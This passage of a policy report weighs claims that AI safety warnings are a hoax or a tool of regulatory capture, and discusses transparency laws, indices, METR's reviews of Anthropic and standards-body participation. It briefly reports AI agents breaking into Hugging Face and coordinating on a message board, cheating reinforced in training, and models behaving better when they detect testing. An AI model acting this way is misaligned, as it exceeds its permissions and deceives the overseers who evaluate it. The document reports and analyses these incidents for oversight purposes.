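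Readers who disagree with the numbers can substitute their own. If they think an ambitious founder would have talked about superintelligence in 2013 whether or not the founder believed in it, the early warnings should hardly change their estimate. A bigger problem is that the two possibilities overlap. Most companies probably have some people who believe the warnings and some who like the publicity, and occasionally the same person does both.

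It is also easy to count the same fact more than once, as when ten articles repeat Vaughan-Nichols's suspicion. Baker claimed in August that "multiple people I trust" had heard Amodei say Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Several people passing on one overheard remark would be only slightly better evidence than one person doing so, and without a recording or a named witness, the remark shouldn't change anyone's estimate by much.

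### How long a secret can last

Another way to test a conspiracy theory is to ask how many people would have to keep quiet. In 2016 the physicist David Grimes published a simple model of this. The chance L that a secret comes out within t years is:

L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

Here N is the number of people who know the secret, and p is the chance that each of them leaks it in a given year. Each person has a 1 − p chance of staying quiet for a year, so the chance that all N do is (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The rest of the formula treats that chance as a steady rate and adds it up over t years.

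Grimes estimated p, the chance that any one conspirator causes a leak in a given year, from three exposed conspiracies: the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance, the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left black men with syphilis untreated, and a scandal over unreliable forensic evidence at the FBI. The lowest estimate was about 0.000004, or four leaks a year for every million people. At that rate, a conspiracy of 5,000 people has about a 2% chance of a leak each year and about an 18% chance of exposure within ten years. With 20 people, the ten-year chance is under 0.1%.

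The model therefore limits how large a believable plot can be. If the warnings about AI were a hoax involving everyone who gives them, thousands of academics, former employees and rival executives would have to keep the secret. Under this model, though, a handful of executives could easily keep a plan to exaggerate a danger secret. Alexander's survey likewise makes a giant hoax hard to believe but is little evidence against a small one.

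Even 18% over ten years is a weak refutation, and critics have found many weaknesses in the model. All three of Grimes's cases were conspiracies that failed, so they can't show how often conspiracies succeed. The number of people in on each secret was a rough guess, and many employees of a large agency don't know what their colleagues are doing. The model gives everyone the same chance of leaking, although a bitter former employee is much more likely to leak than a loyal founder. It also assumes that a leak exposes the secret, when people may ignore or disbelieve the leaker.

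The formula is also slightly odd mathematically. Its yearly rate can never exceed 1, so a secret known to a million people would still have a 37% chance of lasting a year. This makes almost no difference for small groups.

The value of p matters far more. AI companies leak often. In 2026 alone, the standards talks, Anthropic's draft bill and internal OpenAI emails all leaked to journalists. If each person in on a secret had a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, a secret shared by 20 people would have an 84% chance of coming out within ten years, instead of less than 0.1%. Nobody knows the right figure for AI companies, and a secret that could send people to prison would surely leak less often than a draft bill. Since a plausible change in p can make a secret that would probably keep into one that would probably come out, the model is best for ruling out very large plots and not much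 use for judging small ones.

### Capture as an argument against rules

Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is easier to test against actual rules than against motives. Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly support SB 53, the 2025 California law on safety frameworks that seems to have set off the dispute. After the law passed, OpenAI said it could "live with it". The law exempts small developers from its heaviest requirements, so it is poorly suited to holding back startups. Amodei told critics in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones, and SB 53 fits that description.

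Sacks could reply that fifty different state laws would burden a startup even if each one were mild. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that a single federal standard would be better, and said the company backed SB 53 only because Congress had failed to act.

Anthropic's draft federal bill also doesn't fit Sacks's accusation that the company wants heavy rules to crush its rivals, since safety advocates attacked the bill as too weak. The bill could fit the opposite kind of capture, in which a company gets a mild law passed to head off a strict one. Critics of the bill feared that outcome, but Sacks has not made that complaint.

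"Regulatory capture" is also a convenient phrase for anyone who doesn't want to be regulated. A rich investor can use it to oppose a safety rule in the name of small businesses while sounding like a critic of corporate power. Sacks's firm, Craft Ventures, invests in technology companies. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups have been promoting the story that safety concerns are a "psyop", or psychological operation, perhaps on behalf of big technology companies. Johnston admits that the groups warning about AI are also well funded and deserve scepticism.

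The economist Bruce Yandle uses the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" to describe the mixed motives behind many rules. In the American South, both groups supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists because they thought drinking was wrong and the bootleggers because the laws shut down their legal competition. The bootleggers' support didn't make the Baptists insincere or show whether the laws were good. Opponents of AI rules have mixed motives too. Some sincerely fear concentrated power, and some own shares in companies that the rules would burden.

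One way to tell whether a critic is really worried about capture is to see whether any change to the rule would satisfy them. Someone who fears that a testing body will favour its founders can ask for independent funding, exemptions for small firms or a right of appeal. By Kahn's account, Sacks objected to creating any regulatory agency for AI, because models would wait in long queues for approval and America would fall behind China. Those objections may be good, but they apply to regulation in general, even by a perfectly fair regulator.

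Kahn was not persuaded. He cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who often says that a San Francisco sandwich shop faces more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. Food safety rules probably favour big restaurant chains a little, but the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and hardly anyone wants to abolish the rules. The comparison makes regulation look somewhat better than it should, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, and losing competitors does more harm in an industry that has only a few.

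### The money behind the warnings

The funding that Weiss-Blatt describes is real, and much of it is public. Moskovitz's organisation, Open Philanthropy, was by far the largest donor and defended its work as nonpartisan help in managing serious risks. It has also funded AI Impacts, which runs the survey that Alexander cites. That funding is a good reason to check the survey's methods, but donors can't dictate the answers of 1,580 researchers.

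Sacks claims not only that the money exists but that it manufactured public distrust of AI. As evidence, he cited polling in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. But the two countries differ in many ways besides the spending of Facebook's co-founder, including how freely people can criticise technology that the government promotes. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than extinction. Those don't seem to be the worries that a propaganda campaign funded by the donors would have spread.

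Members of the supposed network also disagree in public. Buterin is on Weiss-Blatt's list of donors, and in his essay he attacks a strategy defended by Alexander, one of the best-known writers sympathetic to effective altruism. The hundreds of organisations on Weiss-Blatt's map use similar language, but people who read the same books will do that without being told to.

Trump offered even less evidence. The people he accused had made their case publicly in signed essays, podcasts and open letters, which makes a conspiracy less likely. Restrictions on American AI might well help China, but people can disagree about that prediction without conspiring. Fifteen days after the "hoax" post, Trump stood beside several AI executives at the White House to announce an accord on AI safety.

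### The verdicts

Most of the accusations combine a claim about what happened with a claim about why. The evidence is often good for only one of them, so the table has a separate verdict for each.

| Accusation | Verdict | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| The warnings are nothing but advertising | Contradicted by evidence, most clearly for Amodei | Internal records showing that leaders never believed them |
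| Companies also use the warnings to sell | Plausible but unproven | Marketing plans, or a study of how customers respond |
| Talk of extinction makes the public care less about present harms | Contradicted by evidence | Experiments that follow people for longer than one survey |
| Talk of extinction takes up lawmakers' time | Plausible but unproven | A record of bills that stalled because of it |
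| Frontier developers try to shape the rules in their own interest | Documented | Nothing likely |
| Their safety warnings are a pretext for shutting out rivals | Plausible but unproven | A rule that excludes rivals without making anyone safer, and proof that its authors knew |
| The slowdown call was meant to protect finances or share sales | Plausible but unproven | Board papers or investor messages from before 12 September |
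| A few rich donors fund much of the work on AI risk | Documented | Nothing likely |
| Those donors manufactured public distrust of AI | Plausible but unproven, and a poor fit with what people say they fear | Evidence that opinion shifted where the money went |
| The warnings are a hoax or a "sick conspiracy" | Contradicted by evidence | Proof of secret coordination among people who openly disagree |

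## What transparency can and cannot repair

Many of the accusations that remain unproven depend on evidence in private documents, such as board papers, marketing plans or messages between rivals. AI companies publish a lot, but almost no documents like these. Most of what they publish describes their models, while the suspicion is about how the companies deal with one another.

### What there is to open

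Developers can be open about their *models* by publishing test results, incident reports and descriptions of their safeguards. A standards body can be open about its *rule-making* by publishing drafts, minutes, votes and the reasons for its decisions. Both can be open about *interests* by disclosing who funds whom, who lobbies for what, and when competitors talk to each other.

Publishing facts about models does little to dispel suspicion of collusion. Suppose Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in private on a safety test that their own models pass easily and Cohere's model fails. If they published every score, readers would see three passes and one fail, the same result a fair test would give if only Cohere's model were dangerous. To tell the two cases apart, readers would need to know who proposed the test, what else the standards committee considered and why it chose this one.

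In the boiler case, a published note of who had worked on the question and the answer would have told Hydrolevel's customers that a competitor had a hand in the enquiry behind ASME's letter. Test results on fuel cutoffs, however complete, would not have shown this. Votes can also mislead if nobody knows who is paying. The narrow vote against plastic conduit looks ordinary to anyone who doesn't know that steel companies had packed the meeting.

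But the right kind of data can point to collusion, as price quotes did at Nasdaq. The AI equivalent would be a log of every model submitted for certification, with dates and outcomes. A statistician would notice if the founders' models took three weeks and everyone else's took three months.

Publishing test results addresses the suspicion that a company is hiding how dangerous its product is. That suspicion probably matters more for public safety than the suspicion of collusion, but a longer safety report doesn't answer a charge of collusion.

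### Does openness make people trust a decision?

Researchers have tested this mostly with governments and other public bodies. For *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), the political scientist Jenny de Fine Licht and three colleagues gave people different descriptions of how representatives at a school had reached a decision. In some, the representatives met behind closed doors and then either gave careful reasons for the decision or did not. In others, the process was open.

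Openness made people more willing to accept the procedure, but giving reasons afterwards could be enough. Open meetings did better than reasons alone only when the representatives came close to an ideal of democratic debate, which few standards committees would do.

A standards committee could decide everything in private, write a good explanation, and gain about as much acceptance as one that let people watch. That is convenient for the committee, but it is a problem for the public because a dishonest committee can also write a good explanation.

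The subject of the decision also seems to matter. In another experiment, de Fine Licht found that openness helped less when officials weighed money against lives and health than when they decided on matters such as culture and leisure. AI safety rules involve many such trade-offs. For example, an honest account of why Anthropic's draft bill set its casualty threshold at 50 people might horrify readers.

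Openness can also lower trust. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen, a Dutch researcher in public administration, compared people who read a local council's minutes with people who didn't (2010). Those who received more information thought the council less competent, while those who received a restricted version of the minutes thought it less honest. Companies that redact the most informative parts of their reports may also seem less honest.

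Grimmelikhuijsen and three colleagues then ran similar experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea (2013). The effect of transparency on trust in government was weak in both countries and sometimes negative.

The transparency experiments closest to AI are about officials who use it, not the companies that make it. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), Grimmelikhuijsen used two scenarios in which an algorithm played a role in refusing a visa or flagging someone for welfare fraud. Explaining the decision raised trust more than making the algorithm available for inspection, though the effects differed between the scenarios. No published experiment appears to have used this method to test whether openness changes trust in a frontier developer or an AI standards body.

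All these experiments measured how people felt after reading a short text, not how years of openness affected them. A lower trust score isn't necessarily a failure. If a council is muddled, people who trust it less after reading its minutes have learned something true. A standards body should therefore publish material that would reveal a problem if there were one, even if a glossy summary would reassure more people.

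Openness can also change how committee members behave in meetings. In 1993 the committee that sets American interest rates agreed to publish full transcripts of its meetings after a five-year delay. The economists Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members then became less willing to voice disagreement. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) also found more conformity, but newer members seemed to prepare better, and they thought the benefits probably outweighed the harm. On an AI committee, an engineer from a small company might hesitate to attack a founding company's proposal if that company's executives would read every word. The committee could avoid this by publishing minutes that name who made each proposal and how everyone voted, but summarise the discussion without names.

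### How much the companies publish now

The best-known measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities. Its latest edition, from December 2025, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators on topics such as training data, computing power, risks and how people use the models. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that seven companies submitted a report on their main model, and the index team compiled reports on the other six from public information.

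*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports an average score of 40.69 out of 100. The individual scores below come from Aigazine, except for xAI's, which comes from AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*.

| Company | Score | Who prepared the report |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Company |
| Writer | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | Index team |
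| Google | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Index team |
| Meta | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | Index team |
| Mistral | 18 | Index team |
| Midjourney | 14 | Index team |
| xAI | 14 | Index team |

The seven companies that submitted reports average 54, and the other six average 25. Companies that cooperate can supply facts the team would not have found, but they may already be more open.

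Companies' average transparency score was 37 in October 2023, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. It rose to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. Stanford University (2025) called this a significant decline, but changes to the index explain part of it. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team raised the bar for several indicators and scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. Without those four, the average would be 49, so they account for about half of the fall. But Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, and stricter marking is unlikely to fully explain drops that large.

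The scores are also getting old. They cover models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, and both companies have since replaced their models several times.

The index has a bigger limitation for questions of collusion. IBM has the highest score partly because it gave outside researchers enough detail to recreate its training data. It also had staff on JTC 21, the European standards committee whose membership list isn't public. The secrecy is the committee's policy, not IBM's, but the most transparent company on the index still helped write rules in a process that outsiders can barely follow.

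### What the law makes them publish

California's SB 53, the 2025 law on safety frameworks, has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, largely follows California's model and is due to take effect in January 2027. The European Union divides the duties between the AI Act and its code of practice.

| Law | What the public gets | What only officials get |
|---|---|---|
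| California, SB 53 | The safety framework, with reasons for any important change, and a report on each new frontier model that summarises its catastrophic risks and any outside evaluators' role | Reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and summaries of the risks from models used inside the company |
| New York, RAISE Act | A safety framework and model reports much like California's | Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours |
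| EU, AI Act and code of practice | A summary of the training data and, from companies that signed the code, summaries of safety documents where these help to assess or reduce serious risks | The full safety framework, model reports and reports of serious incidents |

California law bars large developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and they can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of the law. They can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Without this record, a company could black out a passage and later claim the passage was harmless.

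Illinois goes further by mandating independent audits. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to commission them from January 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*.

None of these laws requires a company to disclose its meetings with competitors, or a private standards body to publish its drafts or votes. If the planned Authority became a trade association like the Frontier Model Forum, American tax law would let anyone read its annual return, including its revenue, spending and directors' pay, but the public version wouldn't have to show how much each member contributed.

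### What companies leave out

Even a law that requires a test report can't easily stop a company from choosing flattering tests. Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tried out 27 private variants on a popular public ranking before releasing Llama 4 in 2025. If 27 equally good models take a test whose scores depend partly on luck, the best score will on average be about two standard deviations above the typical one. A company that publishes only the best score can therefore mislead people even if every number it reports is accurate.

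Medicine had this problem with unpublished drug trial results. In 2005 leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that researchers hadn't registered before enrolling patients, so that people could at least notice when a result was missing. AI developers could likewise register their safety tests before running them.

Companies can also narrow what outsiders investigate. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI let three investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, spend six days on its premises. They used roughly 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct what the agents had written on a shared message board. But MINT Research notes that the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI acknowledged in its own account that complex cheating had become more common during one training run, and that training had then reinforced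 it. The scope was at least public, so readers knew what the investigation had not covered.

Some secrecy is justified, for example about test questions that developers could train on and results that could help someone build a weapon. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding information: it could help malicious people, and some of it is commercially sensitive. An outsider usually can't tell which reason explains a particular redaction.

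More disclosure may not help when the model itself is the problem. Rost contrasts today's frontier systems with COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely American defendants are to reoffend. Its maker keeps the method secret, but a court could in principle order its release, and anyone with statistical training could then check it. Some frontier models, however, can detect when they are being tested and then behave better. Publishing the full results of such a test would only spread a misleading result. This difference between a hidden method and a model that behaves differently under test is real, although Rost argues from six cases rather than an experiment, and the sample can't separate the effect of more capable models from that of weaker institutions.

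### What a reader with access can add

The obvious compromise is to let a trusted outsider read what the public can't. The best evidence on how well this works is probably METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an earlier Anthropic report that covered models automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its model, and METR found that it had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small to show much about the overall risk. It judged the report's evidence inadequate. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

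The next review dealt with misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer didn't intend. The public can read a redacted version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the internal version. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

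The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Without those examples, even a careful member of the public would have been too confident in the monitoring.

Anthropic had the right to veto or redact this review. It did neither, although METR made some minor changes after the company commented. Letting such criticism appear counts in Anthropic's favour, but a reviewer who needs the company's permission to publish has a reason to word it gently.

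On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access much like an employee's. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) says that the team has six people, with company hardware and desks, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic can still remove confidential details.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could "accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

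The public learned that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In August the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two and the company thought it more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in that version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

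The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because the speed of research feeds into Anthropic's early warning thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed one of these thresholds, though METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

In both 2026 cases where METR could compare the private and public versions, the private one looked somewhat less reassuring. Both cases are sections of a single Anthropic report, so they can't show how common this is. Nobody knows how Anthropic's competitors would compare, because Anthropic is the company that let METR make the comparison.

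A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, refused by letter on 4 December to give the committee the full report or the missing information, so even members of parliament have to trust METR's account. White accepts in the letter that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

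### Who checks the checker

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to give up the audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. To Gyges, presenting METR as a real check looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

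METR doesn't seem to simply approve what Anthropic writes. In its reviews, it twice called the evidence inadequate and caught an error that had made the company look better. But Gyges is right about METR's authority, because it can't stop a release or demand a document. A law could give evaluators those powers, and an evaluator could also move to another building.

People who already believe in a plot may see any disclosure as cover for it, and a standards body would waste its time trying to convince them. But the body can still give the many people who haven't made up their minds something to check.

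Evaluators can publish more of their evidence so that others rely less on their verdicts. Cotra (2026), one of METR's investigators in the Hugging Face incident, argues for this in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. If an evaluator announces only that a company is safe, nobody can tell whether the evaluator was tough or friendly. If it also publishes its evidence and methods, outside scientists can judge its work. They would still have to trust that the evaluator wasn't lying, but not that it had made every difficult judgement correctly.

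Cotra adds that competitors learn about each other's safety work mainly through public documents, because sharing it privately is legally and socially difficult. Public evidence would therefore help address collusion too. Companies that can read how a rival monitors its models have less need to discuss it in private, and a smaller company like Cohere can read the same document as Google.

### Testing without showing the test

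Trade secrets complicate outside testing. The developer can read and keep any questions an evaluator sends to its servers, but if it hands over the model, the model could be stolen or leaked. On 27 August 2026, Trask and colleagues published *Double Blind Evals*, a technical report on a way around this problem. MINT Research describes it in detail.

Both sides first agree on the code that will run in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner can't read. Each side may hide parts of its own code, but the hidden parts can use only approved functions that can't send data out. The hardware then produces a signed statement, called an attestation, that the enclave is running the agreed code. The encrypted questions and the encrypted model go in, the test runs, and the answers go only to whoever the two sides chose beforehand.

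The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tried this with Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model, using unpublished questions from an MLCommons safety test. AVERI is a non-profit led by Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own questions. The encryption added less than 5% to the computing cost, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review.

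The pilot didn't fully work as designed. Some of Google's code stayed closed to inspection, which AVERI knew and accepted. The test ran on Google's cloud, and Google's own services signed the attestation, so an evaluator still had to trust Google on an important point. The pilot ran on a single chip, while frontier models need many. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and the public learned how the method works but got no safety score.

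A joint standards body could still find the technique useful. A startup may not want to hand an unreleased model to an organisation run by its competitors, and with an enclave it wouldn't have to. The founders' engineers also couldn't collect the questions while their own models were taking the test. But an enclave can't show who picked the questions or why, so a biased test would also run in secret.

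### When openness helps the colluders

Competitors can use public information to coordinate. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices concrete makers actually charged, hoping customers would shop around. Within a year prices had risen by 15 to 20%. The economists Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard concluded that the published prices had probably helped the makers avoid undercutting one another.

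AI developers could do the same with release dates. If the Authority published a calendar of every model waiting for certification, each founder would know how long it could safely delay its own. A body worried about collusion should publish companies' past actions but be careful about disclosing their plans.

### What a joint standards body should publish

The documents that would best answer a suspicion of collusion are mostly ordinary paperwork, such as lists of who attended a meeting and records of who proposed a clause. Publishing them wouldn't help anyone build a weapon or learn how to train a model. Security is a strong reason to keep some test results secret, but a weak reason to withhold nearly anything about how rules are made or what interests the participants have.

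*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) suggests a sensible rule for exceptions to transparency about companies' decisions on their models, which a standards body could copy. A company that withholds information must say why and for how long, and it must always disclose that a record exists, even if the contents are secret.

A meeting log is useful even though executives could leave a dinner off it. If the companies had promised to record every such meeting, an unlogged dinner that came to light would be evidence that they had something to hide. Without a log, its discovery would show only that the dinner took place. The Authority's members should therefore sign the log and agree in advance to a penalty for false entries.

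| What to publish | What can wait or stay private | The suspicion it would answer |
|---|---|---|
| Each member's payments to the body, and the employers and shareholdings of everyone on its board and committees | Home addresses and similar personal details | The founders pay for the body and so control it |
| Every draft, who proposed each clause, and written reasons for rejecting an alternative | Names in the summary of the discussion | A company wrote the rule around its own product |
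| Votes by name, and who paid each voter's fees | Nothing | Someone packed the meeting |
| Every request to interpret a rule, the answer, and everyone who worked on either | Technical details of unreleased products | A competitor's employee condemned a rival's model |
| The date and outcome of each certification and appeal | Entries for unreleased models, until release or refusal | The body delays outsiders and hurries its founders through |
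| A log of meetings between competitors, with dates, names and subjects | Minutes on security, for a stated period and with a regulator holding the full text | The companies are secretly dividing up the market |
| Any agreement to delay or limit a model, with its purpose and expiry date | Technical details of the danger | Safety is an excuse for holding back products |
| Draft laws and position papers that the body or its members send to officials | Nothing | The standard is there to head off a stricter law |
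| A register of planned safety tests, later completed with every result | Questions still in use, and results that would help an attacker | Companies publish only the tests they pass |
| Serious incidents, in a common format | Details of a security hole until someone has fixed it | The members cover for one another |
| Each evaluator's contract, including who chose it, who pays and who can redact its report | Prices | The evaluator is independent in name only |
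| A list of redactions, with the reason for each and whether it affected the findings | The redacted text, which an outside reviewer should see | The black bars hide the bad news |

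## What broad participation can and cannot repair

A standards body that publishes its drafts and votes lets outsiders see how it made a rule, but they still can't change the rule. Critics of the companies' plan therefore also want a part in the work. How much that would help depends on the part they get. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on housing policy, compared public participation to a ladder. On the lowest rungs officials merely manage people's feelings about a decision, and on the highest the public makes it. For a standards body, the ladder looks roughly like this:

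| Form of participation | What an outsider can do | What the body can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | Send in an opinion on a draft | Ignore it, unless its own rules require an answer |
| Consultation | Discuss the draft with the people writing it | Write something else |
| Seat | Propose text and hear the arguments against it | Decide without the outsider's agreement |
| Vote | Help to pass or defeat a rule | Win with enough other votes |
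| Right of appeal | Make somebody else review the decision | Defend the decision, and keep it if the appeal fails |
| Veto | Stop the rule | Change the text or give up |

A seat on a standards committee can give a group less power than it suggests. Trade unions and consumer groups, for example, sit on JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards, but can't vote there.

### The rules of established standards bodies

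Standards organisations have argued about these questions for decades, and many follow written rules on who may take part. In the United States the main rules come from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits organisations that write standards and approves some of their documents as American National Standards, of which there are about 14,000.

ANSI (2025) requires standards work to be open to anyone with a direct and material interest. An accredited organisation can't set undue financial barriers or unreasonable technical qualifications, or require people to join an association before they vote on a standard.

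ANSI's balance requirement limits how many votes one side can have. The organisation sorts voting members into interest categories, such as producers, users and people with a general interest. By the usual test, no category may hold more than a third of the votes on a safety standard, or a majority on any other standard. Consultants normally go in the same category as whoever employs or sponsors them, so a company can't gain extra seats by hiring them.

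ANSI also forbids any company or group from dominating the process through superior leverage, strength or representation. This covers influence beyond the number of votes a company holds. For example, a company with one vote could dominate a committee if most of the other members depended on its computers. But nobody has to test for dominance unless an interested party complains in writing.

When someone objects to a draft, the organisation must try to resolve the objection and explain its decision. If it fails, it must show the objection to the voting members, who can then change their votes. Anyone harmed by the process can appeal, first to the organisation and then to ANSI. The organisation only has to hear appeals about procedure, so an objector may have no way to appeal a bad standard if the process was fair.

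Suppose Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each had one vote in the planned Standards Authority. All three are producers, so ANSI's test for safety standards would require at least six voting members from other categories. ANSI gives two-thirds as an example of an approval threshold. With nine members and that threshold, the three companies would need three other votes to pass a rule, and they could not block a rule that all six other members supported. But if even one of the six abstained, the companies could block it, because five of eight votes is less than two-thirds.

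If Meta, xAI and Cohere also wanted votes, they would count as producers, and the body would need at least 12 members from other categories. Balance wouldn't protect Cohere from the other developers, who would outnumber it among the producers.

It also isn't obvious who counts as independent of the producers. A bank that buys access to Claude is a user, but an auditor that earns most of its fees from Anthropic is harder to classify. *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) notes that balance has no generally accepted definition and that organisations sometimes apply it in dramatically different ways. Openness alone is a poor substitute for balance, since the steel companies defeated plastic conduit by packing an open annual meeting.

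The Authority wouldn't have to seek accreditation, but doing so would give outsiders a second place to appeal. It would also bring regular audits of the Authority's procedures, which ANSI (2025) requires of every organisation it accredits.

In 2000, a World Trade Organization (WTO) committee adopted six principles for international standards. The WTO's *TBT Committee decisions and recommendations since 1 January 1995* (2017) lists them as transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to developing countries. They matter because the WTO encourages governments to base their technical regulations on international standards. Weiss (2016) points out that, under these principles, a standard is international because of the process used to develop it, not the name of the body that wrote it.

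Three American companies writing rules for themselves would fall well short of the WTO principles, which call for membership open to relevant bodies from at least every WTO member and a process that doesn't favour particular suppliers or countries. Developing countries must also not be shut out in practice, which could easily happen if a formally open committee met every month in San Francisco and didn't cover travel costs.

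The WTO committee also prefers standards that describe a result instead of a design. For example, a standard could require that a model not help someone build a biological weapon, instead of requiring its developer to monitor every conversation. Developers of open-weight models can't do that monitoring, but a standard that described only the result would let them look for another way to comply, although they might not find one.

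### Europe's thousand participants

The European Union drafted its code of practice for general-purpose AI models through the largest trial so far of open participation in writing AI rules. A consultation drew almost 430 submissions, and nearly 1,000 people then attended the online opening meeting on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025) reports that nearly 1,400 people took part in the first round of drafting.

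The participants joined four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. Each group was to meet three times to discuss drafts. The Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the groups and write the text, as Euronews (2025) reported. One of them was the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. So the developers didn't write the rules, unlike the Authority's founders, who might.

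But only the developers had their own series of workshops with the chairs. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) justified these by saying that the developers were the main companies the code was for. The workshops' confidentiality rule allowed people to repeat what they had heard but not to reveal who had said it. The Commission promised all participants summary minutes.

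The first workshop took place on 23 October, three weeks before the chairs published their first draft. The chairs used that workshop and the written consultation to prepare the draft, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). The working groups discussed the text only after it was published. Developers could therefore talk to the chairs before there was a draft, while most other participants could only write to them.

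Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German campaign group LobbyControl, describes what the other participants experienced. They had to submit questions in advance through an app, where others could vote for them, and officials normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could react with emojis but couldn't unmute themselves or write in a chat. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants but did not get one, so she wrote down names from the screen to look for allies. Sources also said they never received the promised minutes of the developers' workshops.

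Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression group, said officials told them at the workshop that only minor changes were still possible.

Google made the opposite complaint in January 2025, telling the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed the model developers. Google was right about the numbers, since about thirty companies were on the list for the developers' workshops and some 350 other organisations took part. But the developers had much better access to the people writing the code. Some of this inequality was intended, because the AI Act gives model developers the leading role in drawing up the code and other groups a supporting one, as Gardhouse and colleagues explain.

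### What changed between the drafts

The chairs published a second draft in December 2024 and a third in March 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory compared them and found that several duties had become weaker.

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that developers must assess | A risk for "potential consideration" |
| Data sets obtained from others | Check them for copyright problems | Make "reasonable efforts" to get adequate information |
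| Use of a model to infringe copyright | Prohibited | Make "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk |

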